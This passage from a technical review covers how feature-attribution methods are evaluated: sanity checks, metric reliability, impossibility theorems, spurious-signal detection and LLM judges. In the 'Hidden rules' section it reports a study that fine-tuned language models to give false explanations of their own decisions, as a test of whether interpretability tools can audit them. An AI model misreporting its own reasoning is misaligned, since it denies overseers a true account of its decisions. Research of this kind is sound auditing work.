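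Rankings were much more stable during training. For a ResNet-18 on aerial photographs, Duan and colleagues found only one difference between the ranking at epoch 200 and those at epochs 100 and 150. Developers can probably screen methods before the last stage of training, although this result is not evidence about networks trained from a different random start.

Different measures of the same property often disagree. Tomsett and colleagues found that measures of attribution quality seem to capture different things, and Gevaert and colleagues confirmed this for a larger set of measures. Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks that a method received from different measures varied less than random ranks would. For faithfulness on images, the ranks varied less in 44% of cases on average. They did so for Expected Gradients with every combination of network and data set, but never for occlusion,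 which hides one region of the image at a time. The average standard deviation between faithfulness ranks was about 3.4, compared with 4.9 for random ranks among 17 methods.

Agreement between measures can also be misleading. LATEC's three complexity measures agreed almost perfectly, but all three treat each pixel separately and ignore its position. They therefore ranked LRP, which marks a few scattered pixels, as the most concise method and rated the compact regions that Grad-CAM marks as complex. Klein and colleagues think these rankings do not match what people find simple.

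Stassin and colleagues looked for such overlaps systematically, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two measures rank all the methods in the same order. They treated measures as potentially redundant above 0.9, where two measures order at least 95% of pairs of methods the same way. τ was 0.94 to 1.00 between two measures of complexity, and 0.88 to 1.00 between two measures of sensitivity to noise. Counting both measures in such a pair doubles the weight of one property, as in the clinic's ranking. No two faithfulness measures were significantly correlated in all three settings, so a developer has no good reason to keep only one of them.

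Changing only the value that replaces deleted pixels can change how the methods rank. Stassin and colleagues tried black, white and random values, and with single-pixel deletion the correlation between the resulting rankings (τ) was sometimes below 0.2. Deleting whole patches was more reliable, with τ always above 0.85. Deletion can also move images away from the training data, which Gevaert and colleagues limit by deleting at most 15% of the pixels.

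Tomsett and colleagues measured how consistent the order of the methods is across images, which matters for choosing a method. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* also examines whether the same images are hard to explain for different methods, which matters for finding difficult cases. Its own measures resemble the Grid Pointing Game, but two of the four images belong to the class being explained, and negative scores count too. Positive scores are true positives on those two images and false positives on the others. Negative scores supply the true and false negatives, so the usual classifier measures, such as precision and specificity, can be computed. Only precision can be computed for methods without negative scores, such as Grad-CAM.

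Schiller and colleagues measured both kinds of reliability for the deletion test. The rankings of methods by different inputs had an average correlation of 0.845 on the wine data and 0.261 on handwritten digits. Agreement between methods about the inputs was 0.821 on the wine data and 0.036 on the digits. Part of the high consistency on the wine data may come from LIME and SHAP, which usually did worse than the other methods. The digit experiment included neither, apart from a gradient-based version of SHAP. Tomsett and colleagues saw the same effect when they left out the edge detector and agreement between images fell. A developer who discards pairs should therefore measure reliability again on the remaining pairs, where it is likely to be lower.

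MetaQuantus, a 2023 framework by Hedström and colleagues, tests the measures themselves by applying slight and severe disturbances. They later used the same approach to compare versions of the weight-randomisation test. A measure that passes is stable under slight disturbances and responsive to severe ones, but it may still measure the wrong property.

### What a screening report should state

Another developer should be able to repeat a screening and find out which choices decided it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. It rests on five choices that define a method:

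- **Value function:** what it means for a feature to be absent.
- **Reference:** the baseline with which the method compares the input.
- **Path:** the route from the baseline to the input, for methods such as Integrated Gradients.
- **Perturbation distribution:** which altered inputs count as neighbours, for methods such as LIME.
- **Conservation rule:** what quantity the method passes back through the network, for methods such as LRP.

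A method's name does not specify these choices. In LATEC, "LRP" follows one set of rules on convolutional networks and another on transformers, because the first set does not work properly on transformers. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between different methods' maps of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey trace much of this disagreement to choices that users rarely see.

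For the predictor, the report should give the architecture, the training data, the accuracy and the number of training runs. Arrighi and colleagues, for example, report that accuracy on the ImageNet subset was 89% with cross-entropy and 86% and 83% with the contrastive losses, a drop that a developer who looked only at the attribution scores would miss.

For each test, readers need the replacement value, the order in which features are deleted, the share deleted, the similarity measure, the number of inputs, and the results of the dummies. The report should also describe how the developer tuned the attribution methods. Klein and colleagues tuned theirs by inspecting maps, to avoid fitting the methods to the measures. This precaution is reasonable, but it lets the researchers' idea of a good map influence the comparison.

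The report should include the gates, the date or stage at which the developer set them, and the discarded pairs with all their scores. Without D's scores, a reader of the clinic's report could not tell that the gate had changed the winner. For the surviving pairs, the report should give raw scores and uncertainties as well as mean rank, worst rank and spread. If two ways of combining the ranks give different winners, the report should name both and explain the choice in terms of the task.

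The top-scoring pair in a large screening also tends to look better than it is, because the developer has picked the highest of many noisy scores. Testing that pair again on new inputs, with the same gates and dummies, gives a fairer estimate of how it will perform.

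## Whether passing the checks is enough

A pair that passes screening and scores well again on new inputs can still give false explanations. Most researchers use the checks as filters, rejecting methods that fail and keeping those that pass only as candidates. Critics dispute whether a failure is reliable enough to justify rejecting a method. Tests of attribution maps in use suggest that a pass may guarantee little.

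### The argument behind a gate

For weight randomisation, the argument for rejecting a method has two premises and a conclusion:

- **Requirement:** if a method is faithful, its maps change when someone randomises the predictor's output layer.
- **Detection:** if the maps change, the test gives a low similarity score.
- **Conclusion:** a method with a high similarity score is not faithful.

The same argument applies to continuity, implementation invariance and the other checks, with a different property and measurement for each. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

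Binder and colleagues reject the strict form of the requirement that a faithful map change when the model is randomised, because such a map can keep part of its structure. Yona and Greenfeld reject the requirement for images with a single object, because a random network may also respond to that object. Caraker and colleagues argue that a faithful and complete ranking of collinear features need not survive retraining.

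Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, examine three axioms that many researchers require, and object to the first two as too restrictive. The scores must add up to the change in output from a baseline *x*′ (completeness), a feature that the predictor ignores must score zero (sensitivity), and the map for a sum of two predictors must be the sum of their maps (linearity). They prove that, for a smooth predictor, any method with all three properties returns

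$$\phi(x) = \nabla f(x_0)\odot(x-x') + r,$$

where *x*₀ is any chosen point, ⊙ multiplies feature by feature, and *r* is a remainder. If the features lie between 0 and 1, the size of *r* is at most *LdM*/2. Here *d* is the number of features, *M* is the predictor's largest curvature, and *L* limits how strongly the method reacts to changes in the predictor. A linear predictor has no curvature, so every such method gives it the same map, gradient times input measured from the baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the axioms push methods towards gradient times input and may pass on its faults, such as its resemblance to an edge detector.

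The bound is loose for an image classifier, which has many thousands of features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy the axioms, yet they divide the credit differently for a predictor that returns the smaller of two numbers. Giving up completeness and sensitivity also causes problems. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity, which they consider reasonable for any method. The simplest version of their method scores a feature by the average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary over their whole range. If a predictor always returns 5, every feature gets a score of 5, although none affects the output.

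Other critics agree that an attribution map should change when the model's parameters are randomized, but deny that the test correctly detects whether it has. Sundararajan and Taly found that Integrated Gradients maps had changed, but the similarity score stayed high because it was computed without the attributions' signs.

Haufe and colleagues accept axioms as meaningful sanity checks but object that the axioms do not define a correct explanation. A method could satisfy all of them and still leave its users unsure what the scores mean.

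There is much less dispute about what a pass shows. A faithful method's explanations should change when the model's weights change, but such a change does not prove that the method is faithful, because noise seeded by the weights would change too. Nauta and colleagues call sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient, and Haufe and colleagues say the same of their own statistical association property. Some papers that introduce new methods claim more from a pass, as Jeanneret and colleagues did for their classifier's maps.

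### What a pass is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 200 candidate methods are faithful, and that a check passes 95 of the faithful methods and 60 of the unfaithful ones. Of the 155 methods that pass, 95 (61%) are faithful. Of the 45 that fail, five (11%) are faithful. A failure is therefore strong evidence that a method is unfaithful, but a pass raises the chance that it is faithful only from 50% to 61%.

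If the critics of the requirement are right, more of the faithful methods fail the checks. The table shows the result when only 70 faithful methods pass, and what would be needed for passing to be evidence that a method is faithful.

| Faithful methods that pass | Unfaithful methods that pass | Chance of faithfulness after a pass | Chance of faithfulness after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
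| 70% | 60% | 54% | 43% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

In the middle row the filter is nearly useless, and 30 of the 70 methods it discards are faithful. In the last row a pass is convincing evidence that a method is faithful, because very few unfaithful methods pass. If any change in the maps counted as a pass, every method might pass, as all ten would have in the tests of Hedström and colleagues. The chance that a passing method is faithful would then stay at 50%.

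The chance that a method that passes is faithful also depends on how many methods are faithful to begin with. If only 20 of the 200 methods were faithful, the check in the first row would pass 19 of them and 108 unfaithful ones, so a method that passed would have a 15% chance of being faithful.

Several checks are better than one if they catch different faults. Five independent checks with the rates in the first row would pass 77 of the 100 faithful methods and 8 of the unfaithful ones, so a method that passed all five would have a 91% chance of being faithful. If the same 60 unfaithful methods passed every check, that chance could not rise above 61%. Many checks in the Co-12 list overlap, so the actual figure is probably between 61% and 91%.

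Nobody knows the real rates, because measuring them requires methods already known to be faithful or unfaithful on real networks. The example also treats faithfulness as binary, but a method may be faithful enough for one question and useless for another.

### A correct total and a wrong answer

Suppose a bank rates applicants by their savings, *s*, in units of 10,000 dollars. One predictor is *f*(*s*) = *s*. Another is *g*(*s*) = 3*s* up to *s* = ½ and 2 − *s* beyond that. Both return 0 at *s* = 0 and 1 at *s* = 1. For an applicant with *s* = 1 and a baseline of zero, completeness therefore requires savings to get a score of 1 under both predictors. But one more dollar raises the output of *f* and lowers that of *g*, so it would be a mistake to read the positive score for *g* as advice to save more. The gradient at *s* = 1 is 1 for *f* and −1 for *g*, which correctly shows the direction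 of the change in both cases.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalise this failure. A user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves within a distance δ of its present value, and has to choose between two possible behaviours after seeing only that feature's score. Let *a* be the user's worst-case chance of recognising the first behaviour, over all predictors that have it, and *b* the worst-case chance for the second. For any complete and linear method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients,

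$$a + b \le 1 .$$

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity of ½ and a specificity of ½, which sum to 1, so the score is not guaranteed to do better than a guess. To prove this, Bilodeau and colleagues keep the predictor's behaviour near the input fixed and change it further away until the score takes any value they choose.

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, with some of the baseline's weight outside the neighbourhood in question. Second, the set of possible predictors must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks meet the second condition, but linear predictors do not. In the theorem, an attribution method is "linear" if, whenever a predictor is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

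Two later works describe the result more broadly. Sarpong and Commey, for instance, cite it as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. But the theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which does not satisfy completeness. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient gives the correct answer in a small enough neighbourhood, whose size depends on the predictor.

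The guarantee also concerns the worst case, and training might never produce a predictor like *g*. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and computed maps for 20 test examples per network. They moved each feature by up to a tenth of its range in either direction and recorded whether the output rose or fell, and whether it changed much. On both questions, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. The image tests concerned single pixels, which few users ask about.

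The score of 1 for *g* is still defensible, because it correctly measures how much higher the output is than for someone without savings. But it is a mistake to use the score to predict the effect of a small change, as some researchers do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival.

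### Signals that users did not know about

Ribeiro and colleagues' students lost trust in the wolf classifier when they saw snow in its explanations. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether attribution maps also help people who do not know what to look for. The researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on one of these signals if adding the signal to other images changed its prediction to that class for more than 85% of them.

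They then used SSIM to compare each map with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The table gives the average SSIM on images that contain the tag, for a network that relies on the tag and for one that does not.

| Method | Hands, relies on tag | Hands, ignores tag | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
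| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the network used it. For dogs, the gradient came closer to the ideal map for the network that ignored the tag. Guided Backpropagation, which fails the weight randomisation test, found the tag best but also generally gave the strongest false alarms. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

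A developer who does not suspect a tag may look only at images without one. On such images, maps from the two kinds of network had an SSIM of 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except Guided Backpropagation, for which it was 0.64 to 0.75. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a developer would get no warning from the maps. Although the lower scores show that the maps differed, a developer normally has no clean network for comparison, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight a tag.

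In a further experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Without any explanation, the median rating for a classifier that relied on a spurious signal was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible spurious signals. With these maps, a sound classifier received 4. The maps made people somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the faulty classifier. Only a warning combined with TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names, brought the median down to 2.

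*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general verdict, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown signals. Even if the maps contain this information, a person still has to notice it.

### Hidden rules in language models

More recent evidence is more favorable to gradients. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each copy followed its own hidden decision tree, which used one to four of the ten fields in the input. Some copies learned to explain their decisions accurately, some gave a false explanation that named other fields, and the rest learned no explanation.

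A second language model received ten inputs with the resulting decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool. It wrote down the rule it inferred, and a third model applied that rule to 90 new inputs. Comparing the results with and without the tool's output measures what the tool adds beyond the examples. The last column of the table shows how well the fields named in the inferred rule matched the right ones.

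| Information beyond the ten examples | Accuracy, no explanation | Accuracy, false explanation | F₁ for fields, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 75.5% | 60.2% |

RelP (relevance patching) is a gradient-related method that gives each field a relevance score. It improves accuracy only modestly, partly because the second model also has to guess the tree's thresholds, which the scores do not include. With three examples instead of ten, RelP's lead over the examples alone grew to about ten percentage points. When the copies gave honest explanations of themselves, reading those explanations was the best strategy, at 81.8%.

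Zhong and colleagues also examined what the scores depended on. For RelP, whether a field belonged to the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in scores, and which field it was explained 3%. For the logit lens, which translates a model's internal states into words, the figures were 2% and 47%. So a tool can give detailed output that mostly describes the input.

The benchmark is simpler than real auditing, since it uses labelled fields and a model with two billion parameters. One program was built with the knowledge that the rules were decision trees. It took a vote among the trees that matched the ten examples and reached 77.1%, nearly as high as the gradient, without using the model's internals. The main comparison also leaves out methods that fail weight randomisation, so it cannot show whether that check would have picked out the useful methods.

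A causal test of SHAP gave weaker results. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the internal state of a language model, GPT-2 Small, as a long list of features, few of them active at once. They trained a small network, the probe, to recognise positive film reviews from these features, and scored the features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. Then they changed each of 116 features inside GPT-2 Small and measured how much its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted.

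The three methods agreed with one another, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and none of the methods predicted the direction of the effects. In a second test with known changes, the methods identified the features affected by an added emotional clause with an AUROC of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. For a deleted emotional word, the AUROC was 0.520.

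This is further evidence that agreement between methods does not establish correctness, but it is an imperfect test of faithfulness because the methods explained the probe, while the interventions measured GPT-2. The probe and GPT-2 may use the features differently, so a map could describe the probe perfectly and still correlate poorly with GPT-2's behaviour.

### Testing a claim against random networks

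In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that a standard analysis reported brain activity related to emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this with interpretability methods that produce plausible explanations of random networks. It proposes testing each finding against an explicit alternative, such as the hypothesis that any network with this architecture would give the same result.

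Suppose a clinic reports that 70% of a map's total score falls on the lungs. The clinic then randomises the network's weights 20 times and finds shares between 52% and 66%. The trained network has the highest share of the 21 networks, so the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With *B* random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1).

The weight-randomisation test requires only that the map change, whereas this test requires the trained network to do better than the random ones on a stated claim. Noise seeded by the weights would pass the first test but normally fail the second, because about the same share of it would fall on the lungs for every network. Researchers can also replace the fully random networks with narrower alternatives, such as networks with one block of layers randomised, networks trained on shuffled labels or networks whose training was stopped early.

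*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls beating a random network "a low bar". The clinic's result would show that training affects how much of the map falls on the lungs, but not that the map is right. A true finding can also fail the test if random networks happen to respond to the same region.

A deeper problem is that several explanations may fit equally well, and using more random networks would not solve it. For the function *x*₁ OR *x*₂ at the input (1, 1), "*x*₁ is enough" and "*x*₂ is enough" are both true. Swapping the two features changes neither the function nor the input, so no amount of data would give a reason to prefer one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of equally good explanations. For a network whose input has thousands of pixels, that set may be too large to find or read.

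### Stating the purpose first

Haufe and colleagues propose a six-step process in which researchers first find out what users need to know, then define it formally, design a method for it, analyse the method in theory, test it on data with a known answer, and only then improve properties such as robustness. They criticise LIME for lacking a definition of which features it should highlight, which leaves the algorithm's own output as the definition of importance.

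Users need different things from an attribution map. A regulator may want to know whether sex unduly affects hiring decisions, a doctor whether a prediction relies on a confounded feature, and a developer which features the predictor uses at all. No single map meets all three needs. For example, a predictor may use an applicant's sex as a suppressor variable, to remove a bias from another feature, so a map that highlights sex doesn't establish that sex unduly affects the decision.

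Sarpong and Commey think it is usually meaningless to ask which of two conflicting maps is correct, since each follows from different assumptions. But a precise question can have a correct answer. Whether more savings would raise the bank's score is a fact about the predictor, and the bank can find out by changing the savings and running the predictor again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the predictor directly in this way, which needs no attribution method. It takes a lot of computation when the question concerns combinations of many features, and, like deletion, it may need unrealistic inputs.

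A formal definition can also be precise but fail to capture what the user meant. Haufe and colleagues concede that nobody can formally prove that a definition matches the user's intentions, and they rely on agreement among experts from different fields. Some well-defined questions cannot be answered from the available data. For example, recommending changes that would achieve a desired outcome generally requires complete knowledge of cause and effect, which observational data cannot provide.

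Another way to test whether a method serves its purpose is to have people use its maps for their real task, but the result then depends on the people too. Haufe and colleagues cite a growing number of studies in which explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and AI, and one in which people accepted the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. People might ignore a faithful map, causing it to fail the test, or do better with a false one because it made them look at the image more carefully.

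### Language models as judges

Because user studies are slow and expensive, *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate explanations. GPT-5.4 took the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or ordinary user and scored each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity and faithfulness. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME and three methods of other kinds, applied to predictive models trained on tabular data.

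To check the model's ratings, 48 people judged explanations of one case, a customer who might cancel a phone contract. Across 32 combinations of four explanations and eight qualities, the average human and model ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69. Part of this correlation may arise only because people and the model both rated explanations higher for clarity than for usefulness. On whether an explanation helps with a decision, the correlation across the four explanations was −0.89, although four explanations are too few to establish much.

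The faithfulness ratings are the most doubtful. The judge reads the explanation, the prediction and a description of the task, but it does not run the predictor, so it cannot observe whether a feature matters. It is also given the names of the attribution method and the type of predictor. The choice of method accounted for about 87% of the variation in its faithfulness ratings. For SHAP and LIME, the ratings correlated at 0.75 with the stability of the feature ranking, but only −0.13 with the result of a deletion test. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that the 0.75 correlation may arise partly because SHAP is both more stable and more highly rated than LIME.

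A judge in this position can give high ratings to what sounds right, including methods with a good reputation. Its ratings therefore measure coherence more than correctness, and the human ratings cannot correct this because the participants did not test the predictor either. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend the judge for large-scale screening, as a supplement to human studies and technical measures.

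A researcher could also sanity-check the judge by randomising the predictor's weights, computing new explanations, and showing them to the judge with the same method name and accompanying text. If the judge's faithfulness ratings stayed the same, they would not be measuring faithfulness.
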